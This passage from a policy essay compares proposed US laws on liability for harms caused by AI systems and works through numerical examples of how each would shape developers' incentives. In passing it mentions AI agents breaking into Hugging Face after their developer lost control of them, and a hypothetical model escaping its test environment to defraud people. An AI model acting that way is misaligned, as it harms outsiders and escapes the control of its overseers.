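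Some Republicans want new liability law as well. At a hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley called for legislation to make technology firms liable for attacks by their agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes this position as at odds with the White House and much of his party. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Criminal penalties could help with a problem that damages leave unsolved at large companies, if the penalties applied to the managers who choose the precautions.

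### Who would pay, and for what

The three most detailed proposals differ widely. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), or H5224, is a bill about injuries to bystanders. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, sponsored by Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, would create a federal product liability law for AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model bill that any state could adopt.

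| | H5224 | AI LEAD Act | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The model's developer | The developer, and sometimes whoever deployed the system | Every frontier developer that contributed to the model |
| Harm covered | Injuries to people who were not using the model | Physical, financial, reputational and psychological harm, and property damage | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion of property damage, or major disruption of critical infrastructure |
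| What a claimant must prove | The model caused the injury by conduct that would be negligent, an intentional tort or a crime in a human, and its user could not have expected this | Carelessness, a broken promise or a defect more likely than not caused the harm | The model caused the harm |
| Numerical threshold | Over 10²⁶ training operations, costing over $100 million | None | A training run of over 10²⁶ operations, plus the harm figures above |
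| Latest known step | House Judiciary Committee, January 2025 | Senate Judiciary Committee, September 2025 | Published July 2026 |

Under H5224, a court would ignore how careful the developer had been and judge the model's conduct as if a sane adult had done it. If a person acting that way would have had a guilty state of mind, the court would presume that the model did, and the developer could not argue that AI systems have no mental states. This comes close to Shavell's ideal, because the court doesn't need to know which precautions the developer took. But the developer would escape strict liability if the model met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. If a model diagnosed patients as carefully as an ordinary doctor, its developer would owe injured patients nothing, even if a little more work would have made the model far safer.

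The bill also excludes conduct that the user intended or could reasonably have anticipated, such as a terrorist's deliberate misuse. Oddly, this exclusion might also cover the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was both the developer and the user of its agents, and California says that the attack was entirely foreseeable. If California is right, H5224's strict liability would not apply, and Hugging Face would have to prove negligence.

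The AI LEAD Act covers AI systems of every size and the widest range of harm. A claimant alleging careless design would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, unless the developer's design was manifestly unreasonable. This would seriously limit such claims over frontier AI, because there may be no better design to cite for the worst failures. The bill would also make developers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects, whatever care they took, but its wording is unclear on whether claimants would have to show an alternative design in those cases too. Courts could also infer a defect from the circumstances.

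Under the AI LEAD Act, whoever deployed an AI system can be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach. A hospital would then have good reason to ask whether a start-up selling it a diagnostic model carried insurance. But the definition of a deployer, read literally, includes anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes, so a private user could become liable in place of a bankrupt company. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, adds that the bill would apply to suits filed after enactment even if the harm came earlier. That would help families with old claims, but it could not deter harm that had already happened.

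Of these bills, the ARCH Act would require claimants to prove the least. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when a few companies hold the evidence about design and training. Under the Act, a developer could not escape liability by arguing that the model acted on its own, and contracts that make customers cover the developer's damages would be void. Each developer in the chain could be liable for the full damages and would then recover a share from the others. A developer that published its model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

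The ARCH Act covers a parent company only if it has day-to-day authority over developing or releasing models, and it exempts passive investors and lenders. This resembles the rule in *Bestfoods*. Subsidiaries released more toxic waste after that decision.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents cause harm. The focus on third parties suits break-ins better than deaths linked to chatbots, where the victim was usually the user. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day.

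### Just below a threshold

Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), uses nearly the same figures as the ARCH Act but would have the opposite effect. A frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly, published and followed a safety protocol, and published a transparency report. Critical harms include the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, where the model helped with a weapon of mass destruction or did something unsupervised that would be a crime if a human did it. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill.

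Suppose that each death is worth $10 million in damages and that, under existing law, victims recover 30 per cent of their losses on average. Both bills leave existing law in place below their thresholds. If an unsupervised AI system commits a crime that kills people and injures nobody else, the developer pays:

| Deaths | Existing law | ARCH Act | SB 3444, if the developer qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
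| 80 | $240 million | $240 million | $240 million |
| 99 | $297 million | $297 million | $297 million |
| 100 | $300 million | $1 billion | $0 |
| 120 | $360 million | $1.2 billion | $0 |

A precaution that would cut the death toll from 120 to 80 saves lives worth $400 million. It saves the developer $120 million under existing law and $960 million under the ARCH Act. Under SB 3444 it costs the developer $240 million, because victims can sue over the smaller disaster but not the larger one. No developer would want more deaths, and its reputation and the criminal law would still restrain it, but SB 3444's rule is hard to defend. A second precaution that cut the toll from 80 to 40 would be worth as much to society as the first, yet it would save the developer $120 million under all three rules. The ARCH Act thus rewards the developer for the first precaution by more than it is worth to society,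 and adds nothing to the existing incentive for the second.

The ARCH Act also adds up deaths from all of a developer's models over any 12 months, so it could cover chatbot deaths. But the first family to sue would have to show that the developer's models had caused at least 99 other deaths, each of which could raise the same dispute over causation as Adam Raine's. If a developer's models caused 150 deaths and courts accepted the evidence in 60 per cent of them, only 90 would count and no family could use the Act.

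The Hugging Face break-in and the other incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents fell far below the ARCH Act's threshold, so the Act would not make developers pay for such warning signs. A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat the frontier developer as the manufacturer of its model and define what makes a model defective, so smaller harms would be handled under product liability.

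Even so, the ARCH Act could do a lot of good. In the invented example with γ = 0.5, let e₁ be work that prevents harm below the threshold and e₂ work that prevents catastrophes. If existing law recovers 30 per cent of harm below the threshold and none of the catastrophic harm, the firm chooses 2.13 units of e₁ and 0.93 of e₂, and net value is 10.43. If the Act makes the firm pay for half of all catastrophic harm, the firm chooses 0.8 units of e₁ and 3.6 of e₂, and net value rises to 16.56. This gain depends on the firm being able to pay, and a start-up with $50 million could not pay for any disaster above the threshold.

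H5224 applies its computing-power threshold to each model, so a company could also avoid the bill by keeping a risky model just under 10²⁶ operations. The ARCH Act applies its threshold mainly to the company. Once a developer has done one training run above the threshold, its smaller models are also covered if they could cause a catastrophe. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, recommends regulating companies instead of models for similar reasons. He notes that many thresholds missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from training after the main run, and that a fixed threshold will cover smaller and smaller firms as technology advances.

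H5224's cost condition has the opposite effect as computing gets cheaper. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million and computing prices halve, the same training run will cost $50 million and the bill will no longer cover it. The bill also has a gap for fine-tuned copies. It covers copies whose fine-tuning cost up to $1 million, and treats those whose fine-tuning cost over $10 million as new models. A copy fine-tuned for $5 million seems to meet neither definition, unless it forms part of other software.

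### Protection in return for meeting a standard

The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis in June 2025, would give AI developers a safe harbour from suits over errors their products make in the work of doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals. To qualify, a developer would have to explain the product's known limits to those professionals and publish both a model card, which describes the product's training data, test results and risks, and the instructions that shape its behaviour. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill was still in committee a year after its introduction, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*.

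The RISE Act requires disclosure but sets no minimum level of safety. A developer that admitted its product misread one scan in five would get the same immunity as one whose product misread one in a thousand. Senator Cynthia Lummis expects professionals to put pressure on developers to make safer products. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from her office, says that professionals would remain responsible for their advice and could use the disclosures to choose better tools. Hospitals may refuse a bad product, but doctors may have less reason to do so because their insurance pays most malpractice awards. And if a careful doctor relied on an error that no doctor could have spotted, the patient might have nobody to sue.

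A developer would also lose its immunity if it discovered a serious new fault, failed to update its documents within 30 days and caused harm as a result. Like SB 53's reporting deadline, this rule slightly discourages developers from looking for problems.

Dean Ball's proposal would involve much more oversight. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards, and developers could choose to join one, which would audit them every year. In return, nobody could sue a developer in tort for what its customers did with its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Victims could still sue over a developer's own use of its models. Ball's example in 2025 was a model escaping from OpenAI's test environment and defrauding strangers, for which he thought OpenAI "could and likely should face tort liability". His safe harbour would therefore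 not have protected OpenAI from tort claims over the Hugging Face incident.

Ball supports the exemption because he expects AI to resemble electricity or the telephone network. He points out that victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and argues that AI has so many possible uses that it is hard to say which misuses a developer could not foresee. He also argues that lawyers would pursue the richest defendant, even if another company had built and sold the dangerous product. The comparison with telephones is weaker than it looks, because a developer's model produces its own answers, while a phone company only carries what callers say. The developer can also train the model to refuse a request or monitor customers who make it.

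Under any safe harbour, a developer that has met the standard saves nothing by preventing more harm of the protected kind, whereas without one, less harm always means lower damages. The table shows what the developer in the invented example would do when γ = 0.5, where e₁ is again the measured work and e₂ is the rest.

| Rule | e₁ | e₂ | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full protection for 4 units of e₁ | 4 | 0 | 8 |
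| The same standard, but protection from only half of liability | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Full protection for 1.33 units of e₁ and 3 of e₂ | 1.33 | 3 | 15.94 |
| Full liability, no safe harbour | 1.33 | 5.33 | 18.67 |

Limiting protection to misuse, as Ball proposes, could work like the second row if misuse caused half the harm. So could his fallback, in which certification creates a presumption of reasonable care that victims can rebut. He also suggests that full protection could stop at, say, $500 million of property damage, the reverse of the Illinois bill. The third row depends on auditors who can see work that test scores don't capture. Such auditors would be valuable because real liability is far from the fourth row. When traceable harms were much easier to prove than others, net value was only 10.48.

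The best arguments for safe harbours are predictability and oversight. A developer that knows the standard in advance doesn't have to guess what a jury will demand. It also gets protection from liability in return for accepting inspection, so a government with few experts and little political support for regulation might still obtain oversight. The AI LEAD Act offers less certainty but a better incentive, because courts could count compliance with a safety rule in the developer's favour and still find its product defective.

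Voluntary safe harbours, however, attract the firms that expect to owe the most in damages. If certification cost $20 million a year, a developer expecting $100 million in damages would join and one expecting $10 million would not. Inspectors would then see the firms that most need inspecting, but the protection from liability would remove much of those firms' reason to be careful.

Firms might also choose the most lenient auditor. To prevent this, Ball proposes that when an auditor loses its licence, all its clients lose their liability protection, which gives each client a reason to avoid a lax auditor. This could work better than the shared payments among American reactor owners, because the penalty for each firm would not shrink as more firms joined. But a government might be afraid to revoke the licence of an auditor that certified four of the five leading developers, because that would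 expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once.

### Centrepiece or gap-filler

These bills reflect a disagreement about how large a role liability should play. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare in 2024 that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments set up proper regulation. According to Weil, they think that courts cannot deal adequately with very large harms, that tort law may change too slowly to keep up with AI, and that irrational developers may press on despite the threat of damages. They also worried that strict liability would hold back innovation.

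Weil replied that liability should be central because it directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. He compared AI with climate change. A government can tax carbon dioxide because each tonne does roughly the same damage, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, nobody can say how much risk a given training decision adds, but victims can more often trace harm to a particular system. This reasoning supports taxing carbon but using liability for AI. However, the chatbot cases show how hard tracing can be, and the argument is weakest for harms spread thinly over many people.

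Liability can deter useful innovation. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $50 million, bring $300 million of benefits to people who pay nothing for them, and cause $100 million of harm. Society would gain $250 million, but a liable developer would lose $50 million and abandon the model. Immunity would make the model profitable again. Weil prefers a subsidy, which at $60 million would also make it profitable and still leave the developer a reason to reduce the harm. Weil is right that a subsidy is better in principle, but it requires a government that can identify the benefits and will pay for them.

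Weil also disagrees with van der Merwe and his coauthors about the Price-Anderson Act, which caps liability for nuclear accidents and which they suggested as a possible model. He thinks a cap makes sense only where regulators know how to make the technology safe, as they do with reactors but not with frontier AI. To deal with slow courts and reckless developers, he would have legislatures write the liability rules in advance and require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. He admits that this is partly ex ante regulation. Somebody would have to measure those capabilities before release. He also accepts a role for direct regulation and government help where liability cannot achieve much, for example in protecting models from theft by foreign states.

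The gap-filler view describes today's law more accurately. Weil's version needs strict liability, compulsory insurance and new rules on punitive damages, and no American legislature appears to have adopted that combination for frontier AI. But van der Merwe and his coauthors wanted tort law to fill gaps until regulation arrived, while the Trump administration now cites tort law as a reason not to regulate.
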